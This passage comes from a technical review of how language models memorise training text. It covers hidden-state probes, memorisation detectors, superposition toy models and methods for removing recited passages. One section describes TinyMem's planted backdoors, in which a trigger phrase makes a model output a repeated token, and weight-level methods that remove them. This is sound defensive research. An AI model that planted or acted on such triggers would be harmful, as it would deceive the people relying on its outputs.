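A version with nine secrets is more convincing, because the probe can be tested on a secret left out of its training. For this version, Rupa and Andy also trained a clean network on the same openings, but with a new random ending each time, so it had no fixed text to memorise. The probe reached 100% on the network with the secrets but at most 66% on the clean one. They then trained the first network to imitate the clean one's predictions. It stopped reciting the secrets, but the probe still reached 92% on it.

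The wording was the same for both networks, so it can't explain the difference between 66% and 92%. Confidence about the next token can't explain it either, because the retrained network no longer predicted the secrets. This is good evidence that hidden states can keep a trace of memorised text after a network stops reciting it. The evidence comes from a character-level network with about 800,000 parameters. An equally well-controlled comparison for licences in Pythia would need a second Pythia that had never trained on them.

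### Decodable and used information

A hidden state can contain information that isn't yet in a form the model can turn into a prediction. In October 2026, a group at Rutgers, Bristol and Shenzhen proposed a way to measure the two things separately. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, compare three predictors of the next token at each layer:

- The null predictor knows only how often each token occurs. Its loss is *L*_null.
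- A linear probe learns to predict the token from the hidden state. Its loss is *L*_probe.
- The logit lens applies the model's own final conversion to the hidden state. Its loss is *L*_lens.

They then define

- decodable information: *D* = *L*_null − *L*_probe
- used information: *U* = *L*_null − *L*_lens
- the gap between them: *G* = *D* − *U*

Suppose the three losses at some layer are 6, 3.5 and 5 nats. *D* is then 2.5, *U* is 1 and *G* is 1.5, so a probe can recover 1.5 nats more about the next token than the model's own output step can. In the models that Dai and colleagues tested, *D* was already positive in the early layers, while *U* started below zero and caught up in later layers. "Used" is a slightly misleading name, because later layers may still draw on information that the logit lens can't show. The researchers accept that this partly explains the gap in early layers, and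 they look mainly at how the scores change during training.

None of these scores measures memorisation directly. To link them to memorisation, the researchers trained models on a random selection of maths problems and left out the rest. Because the selection was random, wording and difficulty should be about the same in both groups. If *D* rises by 0.10 nats on the problems in the training data and by 0.06 on the others, the 0.04 difference should come from training on those particular texts.

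Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the worked solutions token by token, raised both scores more for problems included in the training. The effect grew with further passes through the data. Reinforcement learning instead rewards a model for good output. One experiment rewarded a model for reconstructing the solutions, a technique for testing whether it has trained on them before. This lowered *U* overall, but less for problems the model had already trained on, giving them a relative advantage of 0.18 to 0.20 nats at the last layer. *D* showed no comparable difference. The extra training therefore seems to have affected how easily existing information reached the output, without adding much new information.

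In a second experiment, the reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. The model improved on the 64 problems it practised, from 14.1% to 17.0%, and got worse on 64 others, from 13.2% to 8.8%. But the loss on the worked solutions rose equally for both groups, by more than half a nat, and neither *D* nor *U* distinguished the two groups much. Practising a problem can evidently change how a model performs on it without making it memorise the solution's text.

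Dai and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether a text was in the training data. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random training text above a random other text, so guessing scores 0.5. After supervised fine-tuning, the probe's AUC ranged from 0.30 to 0.55 across layers, no better than before fine-tuning, while loss alone scored 0.61. The probe may have had too little to learn from, with only 64 problems in each sample, but here the hidden states were less useful than loss, a much simpler measure.

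A similar probe did better on text from Qwen2-7B's original training. It reached 0.78 on Wikipedia passages, well above a text-only baseline that used word counts. However, the training passages were older than the others, and the hidden states of a 7-billion-parameter model may reflect recent topics that word counts miss. The best scores were only 0.55 and 0.61 for distinguishing conversations used in the later training of another model, Tulu 3, from those its developers had held out.

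### Early confidence in maths answers

How early an answer emerges in the layers may also indicate memorisation. In *MemLens*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use the logit lens to track the probabilities of the digits 0 to 9 through the layers, at the point where a model begins to answer a maths question. They expect one digit to become more probable than the others in early layers if the model is recalling the answer, and in later layers if it is working the answer out. This fits the 20-model comparison, in which memorised tokens became highly probable well before the last layer.

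He and colleagues found that the simple version of the idea was wrong, because several digits often stayed probable through many layers and the digit that dominated early was sometimes not the answer. They therefore trained a small neural network on the whole pattern of digit probabilities, including their entropy and how they changed from layer to layer.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the detector flagged 95.6% of the supposedly memorised questions and 5.6% of the clean ones. These figures fell to 63.1% and 2.2% when the researchers reworded the questions, and to 20.0% and 1.5% when they translated them into French. The detector therefore doesn't depend entirely on exact wording.

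But the two groups of questions differed in more than memorisation. For the Qwen models, the "memorised" questions came from older tests and the model had answered them correctly, while the clean ones came from newer tests, so a detector could separate them by difficulty or by the model's confidence. He and colleagues ran no baseline that used only the question text. They also tried the detector on school and university maths questions without knowing whether the model had seen them in training. It flagged 94.9% of them, and the model was much more accurate on the flagged questions than on the rest. They suggest that much of the model's success comes from recall, but the same pattern would appear if the detector were flagging easy questions.

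Their injection test deals with part of this objection. They fine-tuned a model on questions from the clean group and applied the detector again. The share it flagged rose from 2.2% to as much as 45.1%, and the share the model answered correctly rose from 17.8% to 78.5%. Because the questions were the same before and after, differences in wording can't explain the change, but greater confidence could. The detector also missed more than half of the questions, although the model had trained on them for 32 epochs. A fairer test of whether it detects memorisation would compare these questions with ones the model had learned to answer equally well by training on other questions.

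### Speeches, the Bible and disclaimers

Slonski (2024), in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, chose comparison texts more carefully, matching each of 100 passages that Pythia-1B had memorised, such as famous speeches and licences, with an unmemorised one of similar style and length. Slonski then labelled 10,000 tokens by hand and looked for the neurons whose activations differed most between the two groups. One neuron in layer 10 separated them with 99% accuracy.

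Slonski then used another neuron in that layer to label two million tokens of web text automatically, and trained probes on the labels. The probes were 99.9% accurate, but this mainly shows that they could reproduce the neuron's labels. They may also have relied partly on the kind of text, since the memorised tokens came mostly from a few kinds and the others came from anywhere. A more meaningful result is that accuracy was still close to 100% on a hand-picked set in which both groups came from the same kinds of source.

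Matching passages by style controls for genre and, to some extent, for wording. Slonski also tried to control for predictability by including repeated phrases and well-known facts among the unmemorised examples. This was meant to avoid choosing a neuron that tracks the model's confidence in general. One such activation in Pythia-1B had a correlation of about −0.7 with the probability of the model's top prediction. It separated memorised from unmemorised text, but it responded to repeated phrases and well-known facts in the same way as to memorised text.

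The probes' mistakes suggest what the probes had learned. Slonski examined 1,000 sequences that they marked as memorised even though the loss was above 2 nats per token. Most were templates with a few variable details, such as names, and may well be memorised apart from those details. But 18% were short disclaimers or phrases such as "Click here to", which Slonski did not consider truly memorised.

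Slonski also placed different texts before speeches that the model had not memorised. The table shows the average probe score over the first 20 usable tokens of each speech, on a scale from 0 (unmemorised) to 100 (memorised).

| Text placed before the speech | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.9 | 14.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| "Here is a random text" | 56.2 | 15.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
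| "Here is a passage from the Bible" | 85.9 | 58.4 | 8.7 | 2.2 |
| Five memorised speeches | 87.5 | 76.4 | 52.0 | 25.1 |

In the early layers, the word "Bible" was enough to give an unfamiliar speech a high memorisation score, so those probes were responding largely to the kind of text. This effect had almost disappeared by the last layer. Placing five memorised speeches before the unfamiliar one had a longer-lasting effect on the scores, although it hardly changed the model's predictions. The scores usually fell to zero further into the unfamiliar speech. Probes in the later layers therefore seem to track memorisation more closely, but a high score at a single token can still reflect the preceding text.

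### Detecting with one direction, steering with another

Slonski also suppressed recitation by subtracting the probe's direction from the model's activations. In "I have a dream", the model normally predicts "nation" with near certainty after "one day live in a". After the subtraction, its top guesses were "house" (22%) and "place" (11%). The loss on memorised text rose to the level of unmemorised text, whose loss barely changed.

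This appears to contradict Rupa and Andy, who removed a probe's direction with almost no effect on recitation, but the methods differed. Rupa and Andy only set the direction's contribution to zero at one layer. Slonski worked across many layers, subtracted an amount proportional to the square of the contribution, and used a search algorithm to find strengths that raised the loss on memorised text without changing it on other text. This flexibility could have let the method push the model away from the memorised words whether or not the model normally used the probe's direction to produce them.

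Zhang and colleagues avoid the assumption that one direction can do both jobs. Recognising a memorised passage depends on how hidden states differ between texts, while suppressing it depends on how later layers respond to a change. Their method, gated subspace steering, has a probe direction *u* and a separate steering direction *v*. When the probe's response *u* · *h* is larger than a threshold, in either direction, the program changes the hidden state to

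*h*′ = *h* − *β*(*u* · *h*)*v*,

where *β* sets the strength. Otherwise it leaves the hidden state alone.

The method for finding the two directions starts with the tokens to which the model gives a higher probability than the less exposed reference model does. It chooses *u* and *v* together so that the probe responds most strongly where a step along *v* would most reduce the probability of those tokens. It also fixes the average size of the probe's response on the remaining tokens, since a probe that responded strongly to every token would be useless.

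In Pythia-2.8B, the share of test sequences that the model recited fell from 52.9% to 6.9%, while perplexity on other text rose from 21.8 to 28.3. In Pythia-6.9B, recitation fell from 89.3% to 7.0% and perplexity rose from 19.5 to 29.2. The rise in perplexity suggests that the probe also responds to text the model has not memorised, or that the steering direction affects ordinary predictions. Zhang and colleagues say that a strong response marks a candidate for correction but doesn't prove that the model is reciting.

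### Trained on, but never recited

A model trains on far more text than it can recite, so some researchers look for signs that it was trained on a passage even if it can't recite it. *Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2026) presents memTrace, which uses about 2,000 numbers to summarise how a model processes a text. These numbers measure the model's confidence at each layer, how widely its attention heads spread their attention, and how much its hidden states change from one layer to the next. A classifier then uses them to predict whether the text was in the training data.

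On Wikipedia passages from the Pile, memTrace scored an AUC of 0.89 for Pythia-1B, compared with 0.50 for perplexity. For Pythia-70M, memTrace scored 0.65. The middle layers were the most informative. One of the clearest signs was that the model's confidence varied more from token to token on text it had trained on.

If these figures reflect exposure to the text, ordinary training leaves a much clearer trace inside a model than in its predictions. However, Makhija and colleagues compare memTrace only with other tests for training data, not with a text-only classifier, although they cite earlier work in which text-only classifiers beat such tests. Both groups of Wikipedia passages came from the Pile, which rules out an obvious difference in date, but smaller differences could remain. For instance, the spread of attention depends on the length of a text, so a difference in typical length would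 affect that measure.

The choice of comparison text affects the score. For code from GitHub, Pythia-70M's score rose from 0.67 to 0.81 when the researchers used only comparison texts that shared few long phrases with the training data. Such texts are less like the training data, so a classifier might pick them out without using the model.

The benchmark that supplied these texts also includes altered versions of the training passages, with about 15% of the words replaced by another language model. When Makhija and colleagues tested memTrace on the altered Wikipedia passages with Pythia-1B, it recognised only 14.6% of them. The classifier was evidently detecting more than topics, and may have depended on the model's memory of the exact wording. However, the replacement words would also have been less predictable in context, which alone could lower the score.

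### Memorised, familiar or predictable?

The most reliable way to separate these explanations is to keep the text the same and vary only whether the model has trained on it. Zhang and colleagues did this with pairs of Pythia models. They measured which tokens became more probable when a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on a sequence, then tried to identify those tokens using a smaller pair. The difference between the two smaller models' log-probabilities gave an AUC of 0.95. The trained model's confidence alone gave 0.48, which is no better than guessing. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to which tokens became more probable through training on a passage, and a detector that mainly responds to it is not detecting memorisation.

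By that standard, hidden states can carry a trace of training on particular texts. The nine-secret network and the randomly assigned maths problems both show this, but researchers had trained those models on a small set of items chosen for the purpose. For text memorised in ordinary training, Slonski's later-layer probes provide the strongest evidence, since they had to separate passages of the same style and ignore other kinds of confident prediction. The probes that Rupa and Andy trained on licences probably respond to a mixture of wording, genre and predictability, and it is unknown how much, if anything, memorisation contributes. MemLens may largely be measuring confidence. The first check for memTrace would be a comparison with a text-only baseline.

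A demanding test would use the passages that Pythia-1B recited, stopped reciting, and then recited again later in training. Suppose a probe flagged these passages at the checkpoints where the model had stopped reciting them, but not at checkpoints before the model had trained on them. Neither the passages' wording nor the model's output could explain that result.

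## Is memorised text kept apart from general language ability?

A trace of a passage in the hidden states could come from weights used only for that passage, or from weights that also handle ordinary prose. In 2025 two groups reached apparently opposite conclusions. Ghosal and colleagues found that ordinary training entangles natural-sounding passages with general language ability. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found that they could remove most recitation of memorised text while leaving a model's logical reasoning almost unchanged. Earlier experiments with tiny networks suggest how both findings could be true.

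### Why not one neuron per passage?

The simplest way to store memorised text separately would be a lookup table. One neuron would respond only to the opening of the MIT licence and raise the scores of the words that follow, and another would do the same for a verse of Luke. Switching off the first neuron would delete the licence.

In a study from the AI company Anthropic, *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) point out that giving each memorised text its own neuron would be extremely inefficient, since each neuron would do nothing on almost all text. Pythia-70M has about 12,000 MLP neurons, while the public lists contain roughly 400,000 sequences that it memorised. Many of these are duplicates, but a separate neuron for each distinct text could still use up much of the network.

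Another possibility is superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has dimensions by giving each one its own direction in a shared space. The directions must overlap a little, which causes errors when several things are present at once. Memorised passages suit this arrangement because a model normally recites one at a time.

### Five examples in two dimensions

Henighan and colleagues trained a network to compress a list of 10,000 numbers into two and then reconstruct the list. Each number in the list represented a feature, a property that an input may or may not have. Each feature was active in one example in a thousand, so a typical example had about ten active features. When the training set was small, the network spaced the examples' two-number codes evenly around a circle, so five examples formed a pentagon. The features were in no clear order.

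A simplified case shows how two numbers can hold five examples. Suppose that no two examples share a feature and that their codes lie 72° apart on a circle with a squared radius of 1.447. The network gives each stored example the score

score = 1.447 × cos(angle between its code and the input's code) − 0.447

and replaces any negative score with zero. The table shows what happens when the input is example 1.

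| Stored example | Angle from the input | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 5 | 72° | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 144° | −1.62 | 0 |

The network rebuilds example 1 perfectly. But if it receives examples 1 and 3 together, their codes add up to a code that points towards example 2. Examples 1 and 3 then each score −0.17, example 2 scores 0.45, and the output is a faint copy of example 2, which was not in the input.

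With unlimited numerical precision, this kind of network could store any number of such examples, but storing more would require larger and more exact weights. For 100 examples, spaced 3.6° apart, the squared radius would have to be about 507.

Each example here has its own direction, but none has a neuron to itself. Deleting one example's direction would still harm the others. Removing the direction of example 1 takes away about 10% of the squared length of its neighbours' codes and 65% of that of the other two. Directions overlap much less in a larger space. In the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M's hidden states, removing one random direction takes away on average 1/512, or 0.2%, of the squared length of any other. Deleting one memory could therefore do little harm even if deleting hundreds did a lot, since removing 256 random directions would take away on average half the squared length of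 any other.

### From stored examples to general features

As the training set grew, the network stopped storing examples. With about 5,000 examples or more, it gave five of the 10,000 features their own directions, again in a pentagon, and largely ignored the rest. At intermediate sizes, the arrangement was disorderly, and the network's error on new examples rose before it fell.

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher whose replication appears with the original paper, found the same three stages, but general features took over only at about 20,000 examples. Neither side could explain the difference. Jermyn also varied how often the features occurred. The switch came once each feature had appeared about ten times, which suggests that a network learns a general feature after meeting it in enough different combinations. (The pattern was less tidy in networks with more than two hidden dimensions.)

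Jermyn's experiments with repetition are the most relevant here because language models train on a huge amount of text in which a few passages recur. In a set of 30,000 examples, one example that appeared five times got its own direction and displaced one of the five general features. When more than five examples recurred, the network stored five of them and lost all its general features. Examples that appeared only two or three times had no such effect.

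In Jermyn's rough explanation, learning one feature helps about *fT* times in a training set of *T* examples, where *f* is the share of examples in which each feature is active. An example with *R* copies contains about *fN* active features, where *N* is the total number of features, so memorising it helps about *R* × *fN* times. Memorising the example therefore helps more than learning a feature when *R* is greater than *T*/*N*. The results fitted a threshold of about 0.4 × *T*/*N* when the training set was large relative to the number of features, but smaller sets required more copies than the rule predicts.

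The results from these networks support part of each view. A memorised example has its own direction, as the clean storage view requires, but that direction lies in the same space as the general features and can crowd them out. It is uncertain how far this applies to language models, because these networks have only two dimensions, which makes crowding extreme, and they reconstruct their inputs instead of predicting text. Henighan and colleagues expect their account of memorisation to be too simple.

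### Stories and random strings

Ghosal and colleagues tested the idea in a 344-million-parameter language model built like GPT-2 Medium. They trained it on 20,000 short children's stories that appeared once each and 100 that appeared 128 times each. In a second version, they attached random tokens to the 100 repeated stories. They then used two of the localisation methods that Chang's group had tested to select neurons, switched those neurons off, and measured how much the loss rose on the repeated text and on new stories.

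Removing the natural stories did more damage to the model than removing the random strings. The contrast was greatest with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path of inputs. It removed the random strings very effectively but left much more of the stories in place. During training, the loss on repeated stories fell at the same time as the loss on new ones, so the model had no separate memorisation phase. *Disentangling Sequence Memorization and General Capability in Large Language Models*, a workshop paper that preceded the study, likewise found that training isolates memorised sequences in particular neurons only when the sequences are highly atypical.

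The proposed reason is that sharing requires smaller weights. In the simple two-layer linear network that Ghosal and colleagues analyse, training settles on the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose that storing a passage takes a total change of 4. Putting the whole change in one new direction adds 4² = 16 to the sum, whereas a change of 1 in each of four directions already in use adds only about 4 if the existing weights are small. They prove that under such conditions the network never settles on a fully separate solution. The proof doesn't establish how much overlap to expect, and real language models are not linear. It does fit the experiment, because the directions that the model uses for stories presumably help little in predicting random tokens.

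A failed removal may only mean that the search missed the right neurons, so Ghosal and colleagues also tried to control where training stored the text.

### Giving each sequence its own neurons

The first attempt to separate memorised text from general language ability divided the neurons in every MLP layer into two groups. Repeated stories could change only the weights of one group, the memorisation neurons, and all other text could change only the weights of the other. This failed in two ways. The model learned general language less well, because most of its neurons could not learn from the repeated stories. Switching off the memorisation neurons also still made the model worse at predicting new stories, and this effect grew as training went on.

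The second failure occurred because the memorisation neurons stayed active on all text, so the other neurons came to depend on their output. Confining a passage to known neurons is therefore not enough to make it removable.

Memorization Sinks, the method that gives the study its name, uses a different division:

1. In each layer, 70% of the MLP neurons are shared and active on all text. The other 30%, about 1,200 of 4,096, form a pool.
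2. Every training sequence has an identifier, which selects 30% of the pool. Only those neurons and the shared ones are active when the model trains on that sequence, and the selection is the same each time the sequence returns.
3. After training, the researchers switch off the whole pool.

There are far fewer pool neurons than sequences, so each sequence has its own combination of pool neurons but no neuron to itself. Because a pool neuron is inactive on most other text, later training overwrites less of what it has learned about a story. The shared neurons still learn from repeated stories, and they can't come to depend on any one pool neuron because it is usually off.

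A normally trained model had a loss close to zero on the repeated stories. With the pool switched off, the new model's loss on them rose to roughly 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. If the model that had not memorised them had a loss of 1.5 nats per token, the new model's loss would be about 1 nat, and its typical probability for the right token would be 37% instead of 22%. The shared neurons had evidently kept a good deal of the memorised text. On new stories, the new model did about as well as the normally trained one, and better than a model trained without the repeated stories.

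Ghosal and colleagues also trained models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 1 and 2 billion tokens, mostly web text, with a small set of repeated stories. After ordinary training, loss was about 200 times lower on the repeated stories than on unseen ones. Switching off the pool closed more than half of that gap, with little or no harm to performance on unseen stories.

The method depends on recognising repeats. It still worked when up to 10% of identifiers were wrong, but worked poorly at 50%. In the larger experiments, the identifier was a code computed from the document's exact tokens, so a copy with one changed word would activate different neurons. This is a serious limitation for web text, where near-duplicates are common. The researchers also measured removal by loss and have not tested whether a determined user could still extract the stories.

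### Removing single weights

A neuron may be too large a unit for this purpose, since switching it off cuts all its incoming and outgoing weights at once. In *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) compared 17 ways of preventing or removing memorisation, some of which act on neurons and others on individual weights. For quick tests, they built TinyMem, a set of small GPT-2-style models trained on number sequences or Wikipedia text with planted faults. The faults are either noise, which shifts some tokens in a sequence by one, or backdoors, which replace everything after a trigger phrase with a single repeated token.

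The paper's most successful method, Balanced Subnet, attaches an on-off switch to each weight. It trains the switches to find weights that the model needs to reproduce the memorised sequences, and penalises switching off weights that the model needs for other text. A simpler version, Subnet, omits this penalty. The table shows results for backdoors in four-layer models.

| Method | Backdoors reproduced, number model | Accuracy on other sequences | Backdoors reproduced, Wikipedia model | Perplexity on other text |
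|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.50% | 96.97% | 100% | 63.15 |
| Subnet | 1.10% | 61.63% | 96.83% | 109.78 |
| Balanced Subnet | 0% | 96.79% | 0% | 71.86 |

Without the penalty, the search removed many weights that the model also needed elsewhere, which suggests that memorised text and general ability share weights. With the penalty, it found enough other weights to stop the memorised output with much less harm to the model's other abilities, and almost no harm in the number model. In the Wikipedia model, all five neuron-based methods left every backdoor in place. Two of these were the methods Ghosal and colleagues used on their stories, so part of the entanglement they found may come from removing whole neurons.

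Backdoors are easy to remove, though, because a single repeated token has little in common with ordinary prose. The same is true of noise, which Balanced Subnet removed from the Wikipedia model while hardly changing perplexity (from 56.87 to 57.18). Sakarvadia and colleagues also report that weight-based methods removed more memorised text than neuron-based ones from Pythia, which had memorised the text during ordinary training.

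Example-tied dropout, a forerunner of Memorization Sinks, reserves a few weights for each training example. In these tests it prevented nearly all memorisation, but the number model's accuracy fell to about 40% and the Wikipedia model learned nothing useful. Reserving space for memorised text evidently works only if the rest of the model can still learn normally.

### Flat and curved directions

Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used a third unit, directions that run through a whole weight matrix. They sorted these directions by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values along each one. In a valley, the direction along the floor has low curvature because height hardly changes, while the direction up the side has high curvature because height changes quickly.

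Earlier researchers had found high curvature for a single memorised passage, because a slight change in the right weights stops the model from reciting it. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* explains that averaging over many texts reverses this result. For example, a model might use one direction in its weights for grammar and another for reciting one licence. Across 1,000 texts, a small step in the grammar direction might raise the loss on every text by 0.01 nats, while the same step in the licence direction raises the loss on the licence by 2 nats and leaves the other texts unchanged. The average rise is 0.01 nats for the grammar direction and 0.002 for the licence direction, so the licence direction has lower average curvature despite its much larger effect on the licence.

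To split a weight matrix, Merullo and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model and record the activations that enter the matrix and the gradients that return to its outputs.
2. They find the main directions in which the activations vary and those in which the gradients vary, each with a number for its strength.
3. They pair every input direction with every output direction. Each pair corresponds to one component of the matrix, and the product of the two strengths estimates its curvature.
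4. They keep the components with the highest curvature until these make up a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.

If the strengths were 5 and 1 for the inputs and 4 and 1 for the outputs, the four products would be 20, 5, 4 and 1. The first is two-thirds of the total, so a 60% threshold would keep that component and delete the other three.

Memorised text and other text each use both ends of this ranking, but to different degrees. At layer 22 of OLMo 2 7B, memorised text activated the flattest half of the input directions about 23% more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the top tenth 26% more strongly.

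### Recitation after the curvature edit

Merullo and colleagues applied the edit, with a 60% threshold, to two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of a 32-layer model. They tested it on memorised training text, with 64-token prompts and 48-token continuations, and on 512 historical quotations with the last eight tokens removed. They compared it with Balanced Subnet, which was trained on a separate set of memorised passages, and with singular value decomposition, a standard method that splits a matrix by how strongly it amplifies different inputs.

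| Method | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations completed exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Singular value decomposition | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

Balanced Subnet stopped the model from reciting the kind of text the method had trained on but left most of the quotations, while the curvature edit suppressed both without a list of passages to forget. The researchers did use known memorised passages to choose the edit's layers and threshold. This is the best evidence that memorised passages have something in common in the weights. It is weaker evidence for curvature in particular, because singular value decomposition did about as well in this model. In the 1-billion-parameter version, the curvature edit had a clearer lead, leaving 27.7% of quotations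 against 39.6% for singular value decomposition.

The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, by about 0.18 nats per token. The damage to other abilities was very uneven.

| Task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Maths with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
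| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model correctly calculated that three towns had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. The edit reduced accuracy more on rare kinds of fact than on common ones. Accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed.

The edit therefore seems to separate what the model uses often from what it uses rarely, which includes more than recited passages. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether arithmetic gets worse because the model has memorised sums or because it calculates with precise mechanisms that few texts need. Either way, a developer who removed these directions to protect privacy would also lose abilities other than reciting passages.

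The researchers also do not claim that the passages are gone. When they shifted the prompts, the average correct continuation grew from 6.6 tokens to 13.3. Huang's group found a much larger recovery after gradient ascent, though in a different model. Further training might bring back more.

### Do neurons have one job each?

A dispute about neurons in late 2026 bears indirectly on this question. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) then reported that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised a related model's loss by only 2.9%. It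 also found that some neurons had several unrelated jobs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as features extracted by a second network.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position, expecting superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons, where overlap would cause too much noise. The toy results are compatible with that view, because the two-number code in Anthropic's toy networks resembles the residual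 stream more than a layer of neurons.

The dispute is about concepts and facts more than passages. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer, but also that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A passage could also be spread across many neurons. Even if each neuron had only one function, it wouldn't follow that any passage has neurons of its own. For example, the model would use a neuron that only promotes "charge" after "free of" for the MIT licence, for other licences and for advertisements.

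### Different texts and different units

The type of text explains part of the disagreement between the 2025 studies. Material that breaks the usual patterns is the easiest to remove. Merullo and colleagues found the same in an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its pictures. After the curvature edit, it gave the memorised wrong label for 3.5% of those pictures, down from 81.6%, and its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Natural stories are harder to remove. But the passages and quotations in OLMo 2 were also natural text, and the same edit stopped the model from reciting most of them, so the type of text cannot explain the whole disagreement.

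One possible explanation is that the groups measured success differently. At a typical probability of 37% per token, as in the Memorization Sinks example, sampling would almost never produce a 50-token passage word for word, so the passage would count as completely removed under an exact-match test. Ghosal and colleagues used a far stricter standard, comparing the model's loss with that of a model that had never memorised the stories. The curvature edit might look less complete by that standard.

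Whether a passage can be separated also depends on the unit examined. A passage can be inseparable at the level of neurons and still have its own direction, like the examples on the pentagon. Most of the components would then be shared, and the passage would add only a particular combination of them. This would also explain why, in Huang's swapping experiments, models trained briefly without a passage could do much of the computation needed to recite it. The curvature edit, however, removes a large set of directions that many memorised passages share with rare facts and arithmetic. It separates memorised text in general from widely used abilities, but not one passage from another. Balanced Subnet can target particular passages, and the 60% of quotations that survived it suggest that different passages depend at least partly on different weights.

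*Memory Dial* (2026) uses a training method that pushes a model to memorise more than it normally would. Generalisation remained stable as this pressure increased, so a model can memorise more without becoming worse at other things. This does not establish that memorised text is kept apart from general language ability, because two abilities can vary independently and still share weights.

A direct comparison would be to apply the curvature edit to the model with 100 repeated stories and check whether its loss on them rises to that of a model that never memorised them. The MIT licence would probably be harder to remove than those stories or a random string, because so much of it is stock legal phrasing. Many of the directions that help a model recite it should be in regular use, so an edit that deletes only rarely used directions would leave them in place.

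## Does memorised text compete with the rest of what a model learns?

A memorised passage such as the MIT licence can compete with other text both during training and at recall. During training, learning other text can change the weights in ways that make the passage less probable. At recall, other words can compete with the passage's next word. After "Permission is", for example, the model may split the probability between "hereby", which continues the licence, and "required", which doesn't.

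Contradictory statements also compete with each other. If a woman attended university in Leeds according to one biography and in Lyon according to another, a model can't give both cities a high probability.

Research on passages has mostly looked at training. What researchers know about competition at recall comes almost entirely from facts and deliberately wrong answers.

### How one update changes the loss on a passage

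The most detailed study of competition during training is the one that Eichin and colleagues published in September 2026. They worked out how much each part of a training step raises or lowers the loss on a given passage. A step subtracts a small amount from every weight. That amount is a sum of contributions: one from each sequence in the batch, one from weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly towards zero, and one from momentum, which carries over part of earlier steps. Each contribution changes the loss on the passage by

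change in loss = −(sensitivity × update size × alignment).

- Sensitivity is the length of the gradient of the passage's loss, averaged along the path from the old weights to the new ones. It measures how strongly the loss reacts when the weights move.
- Update size is the length of the contribution, or how far it moves the weights.
- Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the contribution. It is positive if the contribution lowers the loss, negative if it raises the loss, and zero if the two are at right angles.

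Suppose a model had only two weights, and the gradient of the loss on the licence were (3, 4). The sensitivity would be √(3² + 4²) = 5. The table shows three contributions, each of size 0.1.

| Source of the contribution | Amount subtracted from the weights | Alignment | Change in loss on the licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the licence | (0, 0.1) | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| A news article | (−0.1, 0) | −0.6 | +0.3 |
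| A recipe | (0.08, −0.06) | 0 | 0 |

Training on the recipe moves the weights as far as training on the news article does, but it doesn't change the loss on the licence. Together, the three texts lower that loss by 0.1, a quarter of the reduction the copy would have produced alone.

Eichin and colleagues made the same calculation for Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights, concentrating on Pythia-1B. They compared 32 recited sequences, 32 recollected ones, and two control groups of 32 sequences that the finished model could not reproduce. Each sequence in one control group had more than five copies in the training data, and each sequence in the other had five or fewer. They left out code and repetitive text, so most of the sequences were ordinary English.

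They simulated one update at each of 33 checkpoints rather than replaying Pythia's actual training. They used a batch of 1,024 sequences from the end of the training data, and added the test sequences to it to measure how training on those sequences affected the model's performance on them.

### An early lead

In Pythia-1B, the loss on recited sequences had separated from that of the control groups by step 256, and the loss on recollected ones by step 1,000. Pythia trained for about 143,000 steps, so both happened in the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model's top guess was right for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised continuations, almost twice the share for the controls, though exact extraction lagged behind.

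The model was learning basic grammar over the same period. Its score on a test of telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences levelled off between steps 5,000 and 10,000. Eichin and colleagues conclude that much of memorisation happens during or even before basic generalisation.

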